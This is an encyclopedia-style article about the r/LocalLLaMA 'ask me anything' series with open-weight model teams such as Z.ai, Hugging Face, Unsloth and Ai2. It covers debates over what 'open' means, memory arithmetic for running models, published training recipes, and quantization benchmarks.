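# The r/LocalLLaMA AMA series with open-weight model teams

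## How the AMA series began and how a session runs

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the discussion site Reddit for people who run language models on their own computers. In August 2025 it became the home of a series of "ask me anything" sessions (AMAs), threads in which named guests answer readers' questions during an announced period. The guests come from teams that publish language models, or the data and software around them, for anyone to download. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, opened the series on 28 August 2025. Later guests that year included Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, Unsloth, which makes software for adapting them, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit.

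### The forum and its members

The forum takes its name from LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) covers what members wrote there between 10 March 2023 and 30 January 2025. Its dataset includes 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments, leaving out bots, deleted items and one-word replies. In April 2025 the forum ranked in the top 1% of Reddit communities by size. By then members discussed any model that people could run locally, whoever had made it, and they ranged from casual users to people who work in the industry.

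The researchers closely read this archive's most-commented threads on 23 topics, and one researcher did all the coding. They give the number of threads as 134 in one place and 124 in another. Because the sample covers only busy threads, the findings show which views appear there, but not how many members hold each one.

The clearest recurring reason for running models locally is control. One member complained that a company had changed its hosted model without notice and broken their workflow. Another used language models in therapy and had to keep patients' information on their own machine. Members also considered cost, but their calculations reached different conclusions. One estimated that processing 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run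 at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices. The $20 covers only electricity, which explains much of the difference.

Many members also dislike the safety filters on commercial models. One compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". These members look for "uncensored" versions, which other users have trained further to refuse less. They use them for horror fiction and erotic role-play, among other things. Safety researchers worry that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and that users can remove its safety training. The members in the study gave this little weight, arguing that bad actors will exist whatever models are available. The AMAs draw their questions from the same forum, so misuse is unlikely to be a main topic.

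### What members mean by "open"

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run the model and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In an open-weight model the developer publishes the weights, whether or not it publishes anything else. A fully open model comes with its training data, code and recipe as well. Ai2's OLMo 32B, released in March 2025, is an example. According to AINews' *not much happened today* (2025), an issue of a newsletter that summarises the day's talk on AI forums, Ai2 published four things:

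- the weights;
- the training code;
- the data for pretraining (the first, large training run on general text) and for post-training (the later stages that shape the model's behaviour);
- a guide to reproducing the work.

The licence separately governs what people may do with the files once they have them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reviewed the Chinese open-weight models released in July 2025 and found that nearly all had permissive licences, with Apache 2.0 for Alibaba's Qwen models and MIT for Z.ai's. The exception was Moonshot's Kimi K2. Its modified MIT licence requires attribution from very large commercial users, so it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

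Members argue over how much of this a developer must provide before a model can fairly be called "open source." Some say the term means being able to rebuild a program from its source, which for a language model requires the training data and training code. This standard is close to the scientific ideal of replication, and one member, a researcher, complained that "not a single paper since transformers" had met it.

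Others, starting from the wording of software licences, conclude instead that a developer need only publish the code for running the model. An open-source program may leave out its icons and other artwork if users can supply their own, and they consider the weights to be artwork of that kind. Lee and colleagues class both positions as purist, because both try to preserve an established meaning. They also note a weakness in the artwork argument, which relies on the Open Source Definition not mentioning such assets rather than on an express exemption.

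Many members are impatient with both positions and judge a release by what they can do with it. The study calls them pragmatists. One of them called the source of a language model "economically useless" and the weights far more valuable, because hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model. Licence restrictions bother them little, since the commercial thresholds are well above what an individual or ordinary business will reach. They know that companies have their own reasons for giving models away, such as creating demand for their other products, and they accept this as long as the models keep coming. Their argument suits people who want to use a model, but it is weaker for those who want to know how the model came to behave as it does, since the weights come with no account of the data behind them.

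At the first AMA, some readers asked Z.ai for its exact training settings, while others wanted a model small enough to run on their own machines, according to the summary in AINews' *Realtime is all you need?* (2025).

### Why members keep asking for smaller models

To run a model at a comfortable speed, a computer has to hold the parameters in fast memory. The amount is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

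Developers often publish a model's parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller but usually less accurate, because it rounds every number more coarsely. For example, GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller of the GLM-4.5 models that Z.ai released in July 2025, has 106 billion parameters. It needs 212 GB at 16 bits and 53 GB at 4 bits (106 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes).

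| Model size | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 106 billion (GLM-4.5-Air) | 212 GB | 106 GB | 53 GB |
| 355 billion (GLM-4.5) | 710 GB | 355 GB | about 178 GB |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

A top consumer graphics card in 2025 had 32 GB of memory. The model in the first row fits at 8 bits, but only just, and Willison calls 27 billion parameters "an excellent size" for a reasonably well-equipped laptop. He also ran a version of GLM-4.5-Air on a laptop. A trillion-parameter model needs a server, or a lot of money and patience.

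The table doesn't include working memory. A running model also stores intermediate results for its input and output text, and these grow with the length of the text and the number of requests it handles at once.

Published file sizes agree with the formula. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 TB (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), which is 16 bits per parameter. Unsloth compressed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 from 671 GB to as little as 192 GB (AINews, 2025). The smallest version uses about 2.3 bits per parameter, although it is labelled "1-bit". Commenters on the forum explained that Unsloth compresses the less sensitive parts of the model most and leaves more bits for the rest.

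Most large open models now use a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the network into blocks, called "experts", and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Its size is therefore given as two numbers: total parameters, which the computer must store, and active parameters, which the model uses for any one token. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion total and 32 billion active parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion and 12 billion, according to Willison's *GLM-4.5*. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and so how fast the model can run. Memory use depends on total parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts. Some software can keep idle experts in slower memory, but this slows the model down.

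A model with 12 billion active parameters may run quickly enough on a single graphics card but still not fit in its memory. Newer models can be even harder to fit. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has more than twice the total parameters of GLM-4.5.

### From single threads to a series

Forum members discussed developers' plans well before the series began. The archive that Lee and colleagues used contains a thread where members listed what they wanted in a future release of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. They asked for more languages, user-defined personas, and less strict content filters.

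In March 2025, five months before the series started, the Gemma team at Google DeepMind held an AMA just after the release of Gemma 3. The newsletter AINews recorded a score of 279 (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) and 155 comments. Members asked why the team had chosen a network with many fairly narrow layers, and the team answered that it had weighed performance against speed and memory use. Members also complained that the licence's definition of a "Model Derivative" was confusing, and feared that the licence's terms would carry over to anything they built from the model. The newsletter's summary includes no answer from the team about the licence.

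The launch post, "Launching Our New AMA Series With Z.AI, Creators of GLM", appeared on 27 August 2025. It was a flyer listing the guest and the time, 9 a.m. to noon Pacific time the next day, with no agenda. A bot converted the time to 16:00–19:00 UTC, which is midnight to 3 a.m. in Beijing, where Z.ai has its offices. One of the first commenters asked when GLM 6 would be released.

Later sessions followed much the same pattern. A post on the forum gives the date and the guests, who may also advertise the session elsewhere. eliebak, a member of Hugging Face's research team, advertised its session on the company's site and hinted at "a shiny new release". On the day, the guests open a thread and introduce themselves. Hugging Face brought people who worked on pretraining, post-training, evaluation, datasets and software for running models locally, so that people who had done the work could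 answer technical questions. Guests answer under their Reddit usernames, and the news site AI-RADAR lists three of these usernames for a later session with Moonshot's Kimi team.

The live part lasts three hours. Readers post questions as comments and vote them up or down, and the guests reply underneath. The guests then keep answering at their own pace, for 24 hours in Hugging Face's session (AINews, 2025) and 48 hours in Unsloth's. As AINews describes them, the announcements include no rules about how the moderators choose guests or what guests must answer. The early guests all had something new to show. Hugging Face released FineVision, a dataset of images and text, alongside its session, and Unsloth brought new benchmark results for its compressed models.

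The table lists main sessions of 2025, with AINews's figures for the first three.

| Date | Team | Occasion | Score | Comments | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Z.ai | Launch of the series; GLM-4.5 | 396 | 314 | 28 August |
| 4 September | Hugging Face | FineVision dataset | 194 | 414 | 4 September |
| 10 September | Unsloth | Benchmarks of compressed DeepSeek-V3.1 | 281 | 353 | 10 September |
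| November | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | – |
| December | Ai2 | Olmo and Molmo models | – | – | – |

The newsletter's comment counts are from the day of each session, when answers were still arriving, so the final totals are probably higher. The counts include the guests' replies and readers' side conversations, so they don't measure how many questions the guests received.

The series continued in 2026. Moonshot held a session two days after releasing Kimi K2.5, a 595 GB model. Reddit wanted "a smaller one", according to the headline of *Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms*. The Chinese company MiniMax also held a session that year, and AI-RADAR reports that its founder and chief executive took part.

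### AMAs as evidence

In an AMA, the people who built a model take questions from users who know enough to ask about learning rates. The team's answers are first-hand and often cover details that a technical report leaves out. But guests can choose which questions to answer, and in a three-hour session they can skip the awkward ones and still answer many easier ones. An unanswered question is weak evidence of anything, since the guest may have run out of time or never seen it.

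Votes decide which questions most people see, so a specialist question about training data may end up far below a popular request for a smaller model. The voters don't represent everyone who uses these models, or even everyone on the forum. In the threads that Lee and colleagues sampled, half of the participants commented only once, and a small group wrote much of the rest.

Summaries of the sessions are also selective. AINews covered the first sessions within hours, and its entries for Hugging Face and Unsloth consist almost entirely of questions. Language models seem to write much of AINews. An issue from December 2024 credits its recaps to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one from March 2025 credits a digest of Discord chats to OpenAI's o1-mini. Some of the text includes material that isn't in the thread. When a reader asked how Hugging Face picks its next projects, AINews followed the question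 with a list of criteria that the team "likely" uses, from benchmark gaps to computing costs. The list is the summariser's guess, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the team's answer.

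## Z.ai and the demand for training recipes and smaller models

Z.ai's session took place on 28 August 2025, a month after the company released GLM-4.5. Readers asked how the company had trained the model, what kept open models behind closed ones, and whether a smaller version was coming. AINews includes few of the replies, but some answers are in Z.ai's technical paper and later interviews with its staff.

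### The company and its models

Z.ai began in 2019 as Zhipu AI and grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the notes for Zhang's talk *Z.ai GLM-4.6* (2025). In The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*, an interview recorded in October 2025, director of product Zixuan Li said the company's first product was AMiner, a search engine for academics and their papers, and that it turned to language models in 2020. Li told the newsletter AI Proem that the company became Z.ai in 2025 because its older names were hard to pronounce.

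GLM-4.5 was Z.ai's first mixture-of-experts model. Both GLM-4.5 and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air can reason at length before answering or reply at once. Their MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell them as long as copies keep the copyright and licence notice. Willison notes that Z.ai had adopted the MIT licence only a few months earlier, for its GLM-4-0414 models, and that older releases had a custom licence that was not open source. In 2024 the company had kept its best model closed altogether.

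### The missing fine-tuning settings

According to AINews, one member asked for the exact settings Z.ai used to fine-tune GLM-4.5-Air, because the paper did not give them. The member wanted the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), batch size (how much data the model processes before each update), number of epochs (passes through the data) and dataset size, and also asked how to avoid "catastrophic forgetting".

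This is the loss of old abilities when a model trains on new material. The same weights serve many tasks, so an update that improves a model's horror fiction may damage its arithmetic, and nothing in the new data corrects the damage. Common precautions are to make smaller updates, to mix in some of the original training data, or to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × (distance from the original weights)²

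A larger λ protects more of the old abilities but lets the model learn less. AINews mentions all three precautions in its account of the question, though it may have added them itself.

The complaint about the paper was fair. *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025) gives detailed settings for pretraining and for "mid-training", the later stages that add more code, worked reasoning and long documents. Its section on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, gives very few.

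| Setting | Pretraining and mid-training | Section on supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Rises from 0 to 0.00025, then falls to 0.000025 | Not given |
| Batch size | 16 million tokens, rising to 64 million | Not given |
| Epochs | More than 3.2 for the best web pages | Not given |
| Amount of data | 23 trillion tokens | "Millions of samples" |
| Longest text | 4,096 tokens, rising to 131,072 | 128K tokens |

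The team describes fine-tuning in more detail. It first trained three specialist models, for reasoning, general chat and agentic work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps). It then collected the specialists' answers, removed those that were repetitive, cut off or wrong, and trained the base model on the rest, so that a single model learned from all three. Removing the 50% of prompts with the shortest responses improved results in maths and science by 2–4%. Generating four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1–2%.

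Z.ai saw forgetting in one of its experiments, which used a smaller model than GLM-4.5. After fine-tuning, the model could write answers of up to 64,000 tokens. The next stage was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. When the team capped answers at a shorter length and raised the cap gradually, the model lost some of its ability to write long answers and never fully recovered it. Training at the full length from the start worked better. For reasoning tasks, the team also left out a common precaution, a penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those of its starting version.

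Even the exact numbers might not have helped the member much. Z.ai fine-tuned a base model on millions of examples, while a hobbyist often starts from the finished model with a few thousand, and the right learning rate depends on both the starting model and the amount of data. Z.ai's data would help more with preventing forgetting, because a hobbyist could mix some of it into the new material. The team says its pretraining data includes web pages, social media, books, papers and code, but nobody could rebuild the dataset from that description. AINews does not include a reply from Z.ai to the request.

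### The gap with closed models

Members also asked what GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 would need to catch up with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. AINews lists possible causes of the gap, from computing power to human feedback, but these seem to be its own speculation. AINews includes no answer from the team.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-4.5 had ranked third on average across 12 benchmarks, behind OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 and just ahead of Claude Opus 4. The comparison dates from 28 July, ten days before OpenAI released GPT-5. Results varied by task. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, GLM-4.5 scored 26.4%, well above Claude Opus 4 (18.8%) and a little below OpenAI's o4-mini-high (28.3%).

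Li was more modest in October, telling the interviewers that Z.ai's performance was "not on par" with the top closed models. Chips are a likelier cause of the gap than staff numbers. Li said that Z.ai's chips were a compromise between performance and cost, but put the core team at 100 to 200 people, about the size that one interviewer, Nathan Lambert of Ai2, gave for American laboratories.

The gap was fairly small by then on at least one measure. On LMArena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. When The Cognitive Revolution republished the interview, Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6 was about 65 points behind the leaders there. Ratings of this kind convert into an expected share of wins for a model that trails by d points:

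expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

A 65-point deficit corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons. By August 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 for first place among open models. The business news site KrASIA reported that it was in the same performance tier as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Large models and the promised small one

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. Members asked whether Z.ai would build dense models larger than 32 billion parameters or concentrate on large mixtures of experts. Someone asked a similar question on GLM-4.5's Hugging Face page, under the heading "Will there still be 32B dense models?"

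The company had a good reason to prefer mixtures of experts. GLM-4.5 needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 32 billion parameters, but it has to store eleven times as many parameters. A company that serves thousands of customers can spread the cost of the extra memory among them, while someone running the model at home has to buy all of it. Z.ai's later flagships went further in the same direction. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

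One member asked about smaller models, the size of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B or Alibaba's Qwen 30B-A3B, which has 30 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones. AINews reports that a co-host confirmed a plan to train a smaller mixture-of-experts model "comparable to GPT-OSS-20B". A member posted a screenshot of the exchange in a separate thread titled "glm mini will be comming", which reached a score of 191.

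Commenters there could not tell whether "comparable" meant similar in size or in quality. The difference matters to anyone with limited memory. According to AINews' *Open models are all you need?* (2025), another member described a week later running GPT-OSS-20B on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 16 GB, where it only just fitted. A larger model of the same quality would not have fitted on that machine. Other members wanted more than 20 billion parameters. One proposed 38 billion total and 6 billion active, because Qwen's 3 billion active parameters seemed too few for long reasoning.

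In October Li mentioned an "upcoming 4.6 Air", which suggested another mid-sized model. When Z.ai released GLM-4.7 on 22 December without an Air version, AINews noted that at least one member was disappointed. It is unclear whether Z.ai held a second AMA around that release. AINews' *a quiet day* (December 2025), which covers 23 and 24 December, doesn't list one, but it includes only one post from r/LocalLLaMA.

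The closest match to the promised model is GLM-4.7-Flash, which Z.ai had published on Hugging Face by 19 January 2026, nearly five months after the AMA. AINews' *a quiet day* (January 2026) lists it as a 30-billion-parameter coding model for local use. That makes it 50% larger than GPT-OSS-20B but the same size as the Qwen model in the original question. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 15 GB before any working memory, so it suits a 24 GB graphics card but not the 16 GB MacBook. If the co-host was referring to size, the model only loosely fulfils the promise.

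### Safety and the reasons for releasing weights

AINews lists no question from the session about safety training, refusals, political censorship or Z.ai's reasons for releasing weights. But it covers only a handful of the 314 comments, so members may well have raised these topics.

The GLM-4.5 Team says human annotators compared the model's responses and chose the better ones, considering safety alongside qualities such as factual correctness and how well a response followed instructions. The team used these choices to train a second model, which helped score GLM-4.5's answers during reinforcement learning. The team also trained against specific faults, but the examples it gives are mixed languages, repetition and bad formatting rather than safety problems.

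When the interviewers asked about people who become emotionally attached to chatbots, Li, who studied AI safety at MIT, said that colleagues had read OpenAI's recent post on making ChatGPT less addictive, but that Z.ai had to catch up on performance first. Li added that each new round of training data can change a model's behaviour dramatically, so a correction made to one version would be out of date in the next. Z.ai would therefore need to repeat the work for every release, but that is a weak reason to put it off. Meanwhile, to improve GLM-4.6 at role-play, where attachment is an obvious risk, Z.ai had trained it on data that taught it to stay in character through very long instructions.

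Li had both scientific and commercial reasons for releasing weights. Z.ai wanted to contribute to research, but it also knew that many American companies would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers. With open weights, those companies can run GLM on their own chips or through an American host. The success of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 had persuaded Z.ai that a company could give its model away and still earn money from it. Chinese customers also pay attention to a model's reputation abroad.

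The strategy leads customers to ask why they should pay Z.ai for a model they can run themselves. Li's answer was to offer faster service, added tools such as web search, and a subscription for programmers. He said that the company had built its overseas business largely through X and Reddit, where people were still asking what GLM was, and that the United States provided half of its overseas revenue. This helps explain why Z.ai's staff would answer questions on Reddit after midnight in Beijing.

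Z.ai has kept to the policy for its main text models, including the MIT-licensed GLM-5.2, but its vision model GLM-5V-Turbo is not open-weight, as Willison points out.

### Qwen3-Max and the absent Qwen team

Alibaba's Qwen team does not appear to have held an AMA on the forum, although members often compared other models to Qwen's. In early September 2025 a post teasing Qwen3-Max, a very large new model, scored 988, more than twice the score of Z.ai's AMA. Some commenters worried that the model would be closed, according to AINews' *everyone's a decacorn now* (2025). They wanted weights they could fine-tune and host themselves.

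The worry was justified. Alibaba launched a preview of Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, through its chat site and paid API. AINews expected the weights to follow "in short order", but in late October Li still described it as a closed commercial model. Size alone did not prevent Alibaba from releasing the weights, since Moonshot released those of an updated trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in the same week as the preview.

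Even with open weights, few members could have run a model of that size at home, but they could have chosen between hosting companies and kept using a version after Alibaba replaced it. Alibaba's approach was more useful than Z.ai's to members with a single graphics card, because Alibaba released the weights of its smaller models and sold access to its largest. Z.ai released the weights of its largest model and took months to produce a small one.

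## Hugging Face, Ai2 and Unsloth on open data, recipes and tools

Hugging Face and Ai2 publish their models' training data, code and settings, whereas Z.ai and Alibaba keep their data private. Unsloth makes software for fine-tuning and shrinking models that other teams have released. AINews attributes no answers to Hugging Face or Unsloth, and coverage of Ai2's session includes neither questions nor answers. Some of the members' questions have answers in the teams' own publications.

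### Hugging Face's session and its datasets

The guests on 4 September 2025 came from Hugging Face's science team, which trains the SmolLM family of small language models. The team releases its full training pipelines because, as Hugging Face points out, the developers of most leading models do not. It also builds datasets, including FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages for pretraining, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset filtered for educational content.

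FineVision, the dataset released with the session, is for training models that answer questions about images. AINews gives its size as 17.3 million images and 24.3 million samples from more than 200 sources. The samples contain 88.9 million exchanges and 9.5 billion tokens of answers, or about 107 tokens per answer. The team reported an average gain of more than 20% across ten benchmarks, and new abilities such as counting objects and navigating a computer screen. AINews doesn't mention what the 20% is measured against.

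Members mainly asked which design choices in SmolLM had surprised the team by working, how the team picks its next projects, and whether it would train models above 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face had already covered much of the first question in a long account of how it built SmolLM3, published in July.

### What a published recipe contains

SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, and at 4 bits each they take up only 1.5 GB. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives the learning rate (0.0002), the batch size (2.36 million tokens), the hardware (384 Nvidia H100 chips for 24 days) and the names of the datasets. It also gives the mixture of data at each stage of pretraining:

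| Stage | Tokens so far | Web pages | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8 trillion | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| 2 | 8 to 10 trillion | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 10 to 11.1 trillion | 63% | 24% | 13% |

The team saved its best maths and code data for stage 3, the last stage of training. This stage is a tenth of the training but contains about a quarter of all the maths data. It roughly coincides with the period when the learning rate falls to zero and the model's weights settle.

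The recipe also explains how the team tested its choices. One test concerned attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In standard multi-head attention, many "heads" search the earlier text in parallel, and each stores its own keys and values, the numbers it searches through and retrieves. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. The memory this takes is:

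bytes per token of text = 2 × layers × sets of keys and values × numbers per key × bytes per number

A model with 16 heads that share four sets therefore needs a quarter of the memory for a long conversation. Sharing could make the model worse, so Hugging Face tested it by training 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Grouped-query attention matched multi-head attention. Each test run used less than 1% of the final run's tokens, so the team could try many ideas this way. Such a test would miss a small difference that only appears after trillions of tokens.

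Hugging Face took another change from Ai2, which had stopped applying weight decay to the part of OLMo 2 that turns tokens into numbers. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero. Hugging Face found that removing it there made training more stable without reducing performance.

Some of the results are the kind of surprise the member asked about. Adding extra books and code repositories did not improve SmolLM3's handling of long texts. Training on the ordinary mixture in longer pieces was enough, with some changes to how the model encodes word order. Removing position information from every fourth layer improved results on long texts without harming those on short ones.

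Training the model to reason, on the other hand, damaged its ability with long texts. This is the forgetting that a member had asked Z.ai about a week before the session, and Hugging Face's remedy was cheap. It averaged several copies of the finished model and mixed in an earlier version that still handled long texts well:

final weights = 0.9 × averaged finished model + 0.1 × earlier version

The mixture recovered the base model's score on a benchmark of texts up to 128,000 tokens long, without further training. A hobbyist with two versions of a model could try this on an ordinary computer.

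For post-training, Hugging Face used 1.8 billion tokens of example answers from 22 datasets, and went through them four times. It then trained the model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, with a method related to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO gives each answer a score:

score = β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability before this stage)

Training widens the difference between the two scores, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. For the reasoning mode, the team took the better answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, instead of asking people to choose between answers.

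This makes the recipe less complete than it appears. Anyone can reuse the Qwen answers, but Alibaba has not published the data it used to train Qwen. Some of the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek's R1, and DeepSeek has not published that model's training data either. Hugging Face had also not released all of its own material when it published the account in July. The datasets were "coming shortly", and the mixture of example answers was to follow.

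Training SmolLM3 took about 221,000 chip-hours (384 chips running for 24 days). A dense 30-billion-parameter model needs roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token, so training one on the same data with the same chips would take about eight months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the cost would rise from about $440,000 to $4.4 million, not counting failed runs or tests. AINews includes no answer about whether Hugging Face planned to spend that much on a larger model.

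AINews lists no question about safety or misuse either. During fine-tuning the team tracked maths, code, general reasoning, instruction following and languages, and its account of SmolLM3 describes no safety tests. Yet that same week members were discussing Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice, a model that generates speech and can imitate a voice from a short sample. Microsoft had deleted the code and removed two versions of the model from Hugging Face, and nobody on the forum knew why. Some expected it to return with stricter filters and urged others to save the original, which was still available on another site. Commenters pointed out that its MIT licence allowed anyone to upload it again.

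### Ai2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 held its session on Tuesday 16 December 2025, with researchers from the teams behind Olmo, its language models, and Molmo, its models for images and video. According to LLM Daily (2025), a newsletter about language models, the session ran from 1 to 2 p.m. Pacific time, and members could send in questions beforehand. LLM Daily's next issue linked to the thread on r/LocalLLaMA. Neither issue includes any of the questions or answers, including any on data, licences or safety training, and AINews' *OpenAI GPT Image-1.5 claims to beat Nano Banana Pro* (2025), which covers the same day, doesn't mention the session.

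Ai2 had released the Olmo 3 models in November. Ettinger and colleagues (2025) submitted the technical paper, *Olmo 3*, the day before the session, and Molmo 2 came out the day of the session.

Ai2 published the data and code for Olmo 3 along with the weights, as it had for OLMo 32B. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), by Nathan Lambert, who was then at Ai2, also lists training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The pretraining dataset, Dolma 3, has 5.9 trillion tokens, and Ai2 (2025) says it released all of them. With the checkpoints, a researcher can see when an ability or unwanted behavior first appeared and then look up what data the model was being trained on at the time, neither of which is possible with the weights alone.

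Ai2 also has a tool for this, OlmoTrace, launched in April 2025. It finds documents in Olmo's training data that contain text matching one of the model's answers. A match can show that a false claim or a dangerous instruction was in the training data. It can't prove that a particular document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from many others that word it differently.

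Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), Willison counted four versions of the smaller model and two of the larger. The 32-billion-parameter models need 16 GB for their weights at 4 bits, plus working memory, so they suit the people with a single graphics card who had asked Z.ai for something smaller. Ai2 describes the reasoning version as competitive with Qwen 3. If that is accurate, it suggests that fully open models no longer perform much worse than less open ones at this size. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models.

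Molmo 2 is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to AINews. Ai2 stresses that it did not copy any of the new training data from the outputs of proprietary models. However, at least some versions build on Qwen3, so they were partly trained on data that Ai2 cannot publish.

Few other developers are as open. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed Ai2 and Hugging Face among the developers of open-source models, and Qwen, Kimi and GLM among the models that are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

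### How Unsloth compresses a model

The brothers Daniel and Michael Han founded Unsloth in 2023. They brought compressed versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 to their session on 10 September 2025, including one of 192 GB. AINews reports a 75% reduction in size, but going from 671 GB to 192 GB is a 71% reduction.

Ordinary quantization treats the whole model alike. Each parameter has to take one of a limited number of values: 256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits and only four at 2 bits. At 2 bits the rounding errors are large, and in some layers they spoil everything that follows. Unsloth's method is selective:

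1. It runs sample text through the model and records which weights have the most influence on the output.
2. It gives the sensitive layers more bits and the others fewer.
3. Within each layer, it chooses the rounded values so that the important weights change least.
4. It tests the result and adjusts the choice of layers.

The usual way to do the third step is to minimise a weighted error:

error = sum of importance × (original weight − rounded weight)²

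The method works because the sensitive layers can be a small part of the model. In a hypothetical split, not Unsloth's actual recipe, 5% of the parameters stay at 8 bits and the other 95% go down to 2 bits. The average is 2.3 bits (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 2), and the file is 193 GB, almost exactly the size of Unsloth's smallest version. That is only 25 GB more than if every parameter were at 2 bits.

Commenters gave a similar explanation, but AINews summarised it as heavy compression of the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the normalisation layers. Those parts hold well under 1% of the parameters in a model like this, so compressing them can't account for the saving. Most of it must come from the experts, which hold nearly all the parameters.

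Daniel Han posted some of the test results on X, and AINews summarises them. Keeping one small part of the attention layers at 8 bits instead of 4 improved accuracy by 2%. Giving more bits to the shared experts, which the model uses for every token, barely helped and made the model 1.5 to 2 times slower.

### The benchmark and members' doubts

Unsloth tested the compressed models on Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The model gets two attempts at each exercise. Unsloth ran the benchmark about three times for each version and reported the median. These are its own results:

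| Version of DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasons before answering? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "1-bit" (192 GB) | No | Better than GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| 3-bit | Yes | Better than Claude 4 Opus with reasoning |
| 5-bit | No | Equal to Claude 4 Opus without reasoning |

Unsloth also reported that several other people's 1-bit and 2-bit versions failed to load or produced nonsense.

Members asked how a 1-bit model could beat models at full precision. One reason is that the file is not really 1-bit. Another is that GPT-4.1 and Claude are different models, and a strong model can lose a good deal in compression and still beat a weaker one.

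A fairer test compares DeepSeek-V3.1 before and after compression. In Han's notes, the 3-bit version was close to the original, and accuracy fell much less at low bit counts when the model reasoned first. One coding benchmark can't show whether compression has harmed other abilities, such as writing in less common languages, or changed how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

Some members had found Unsloth's files as good as the hosted versions of the same models. They recommended 4-bit files for everyday use and 5-bit files for coding. Most of them still can't run a 192 GB model, which would exactly fill six 32 GB graphics cards, leaving no room for working memory.

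### Training speed, several graphics cards and beginners

Unsloth's other product is software for fine-tuning. Updating every parameter of a model takes far more memory than running it, so most hobbyists use a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition:

new weights = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, it has 16.8 million numbers. B and A can each be 16 numbers wide and have 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at 4 bits.

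Unsloth advertises fine-tuning that is 2.2 times faster and uses 80% less memory, figures that come from two different cases in its own table. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B is 2.2 times faster and uses 73% less memory, while a type of reinforcement learning is 1.5 times faster and uses 80% less.

At the session, members asked when and how training mixture-of-experts models would get faster. These models are hard to train efficiently because different tokens go to different experts. Some experts receive too few tokens to keep a chip busy, and if the experts are on different chips, tokens have to move between chips. AINews lists common remedies without attributing any to Unsloth. In December it reported an Unsloth release that made training three times faster, but the headline referred to language models in general.

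Members also asked for DPO and GRPO to work across several graphics cards in one machine. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from those that score above the group's average. Extra cards would help because generating all those answers takes time. In February 2025, Han and Han (2025) had told users that multi-GPU support and a product called Unsloth Studio were "still on the way", and members were still asking for multi-GPU support seven months later.

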